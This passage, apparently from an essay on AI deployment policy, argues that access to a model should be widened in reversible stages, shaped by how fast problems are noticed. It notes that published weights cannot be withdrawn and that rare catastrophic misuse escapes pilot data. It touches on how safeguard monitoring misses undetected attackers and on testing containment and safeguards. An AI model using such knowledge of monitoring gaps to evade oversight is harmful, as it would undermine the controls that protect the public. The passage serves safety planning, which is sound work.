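Tightening the limit should require much less evidence than widening it, because keeping a model online for a day when it should be offline could do far more damage than taking it offline unnecessarily, which loses some revenue and goodwill. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2025, saying that if a model needed safeguards the company couldn't put in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

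How quickly a company can withdraw a stage also limits how large the stage should be. At 10,000 sessions a day, a company that takes a week to notice a problem will run 70,000 more sessions before it does. If 0.1% of them cause an incident, that is 70 incidents. If it notices within an hour, the expected number of incidents is less than one. A company that improves its monitoring can therefore justify a larger stage without learning anything new about the model.

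Withdrawal stops further use, which is enough for many problems, but even a fast withdrawal doesn't undo what has already happened. Attackers keep the flaws they have found and the programs they have written, a competitor may have trained another model on the answers, and a leaked secret can't be made secret again.

None of this works for published weights. Once people have copied them, the developer can't switch them off, count sessions, see incidents, replace safeguards that users remove, or respond when better scaffolds make the model more dangerous. Offering the model through its own servers first will teach the developer something about ordinary use, but publishing the weights is still a single step that it can't reverse. The evidence has to be good enough before then, which is why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker would before publishing it.

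### Harms too rare and severe to learn from

Widening access in steps works well for learning about mistakes that are frequent and small. A model that sometimes deletes the wrong file will do so early, when few people are using it. A few users will lose some work, but the developer can fix the fault before the next stage, which keeps the total damage low.

Suppose instead that one session in 10 million helps someone carry out an attack that kills thousands of people. A pilot of 3,000 sessions has a 0.03% chance of including such a session, so it will almost certainly look clean. The chance of at least one rises to 63% over 10 million sessions, and the developer should expect three attacks over the 30 million sessions that the bound requires.

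Delay makes the record even less useful. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack may need months of work after the last conversation. In that time, the developer could complete several stages without seeing any harm and widen access at each one.

Developers can count warning signs, which are far more common than disasters. If safeguards stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts at serious misuse, a rise in blocked attempts will show up long before one succeeds. Bishop and colleagues describe the same approach for vehicles, in which engineers count near misses and the times a human driver has to take over. They add that the main difficulty is knowing how these signs relate to actual accidents. With an AI model, the figure of 999 would itself have to come from tests of the safeguards, and the count leaves out any attacker the safeguards never notice.

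For harms like these, the decision to widen has to rest on evidence gathered before the wider use begins, from strong elicitation, attempts to break the containment, and attacks on the safeguards by skilled people. Anthropic's condition for a general release of Mythos-level models was vague but of the right kind. Use by 200 vetted organisations, however long it went without incident, could not have shown that the safeguards would stop misuse by someone unvetted.
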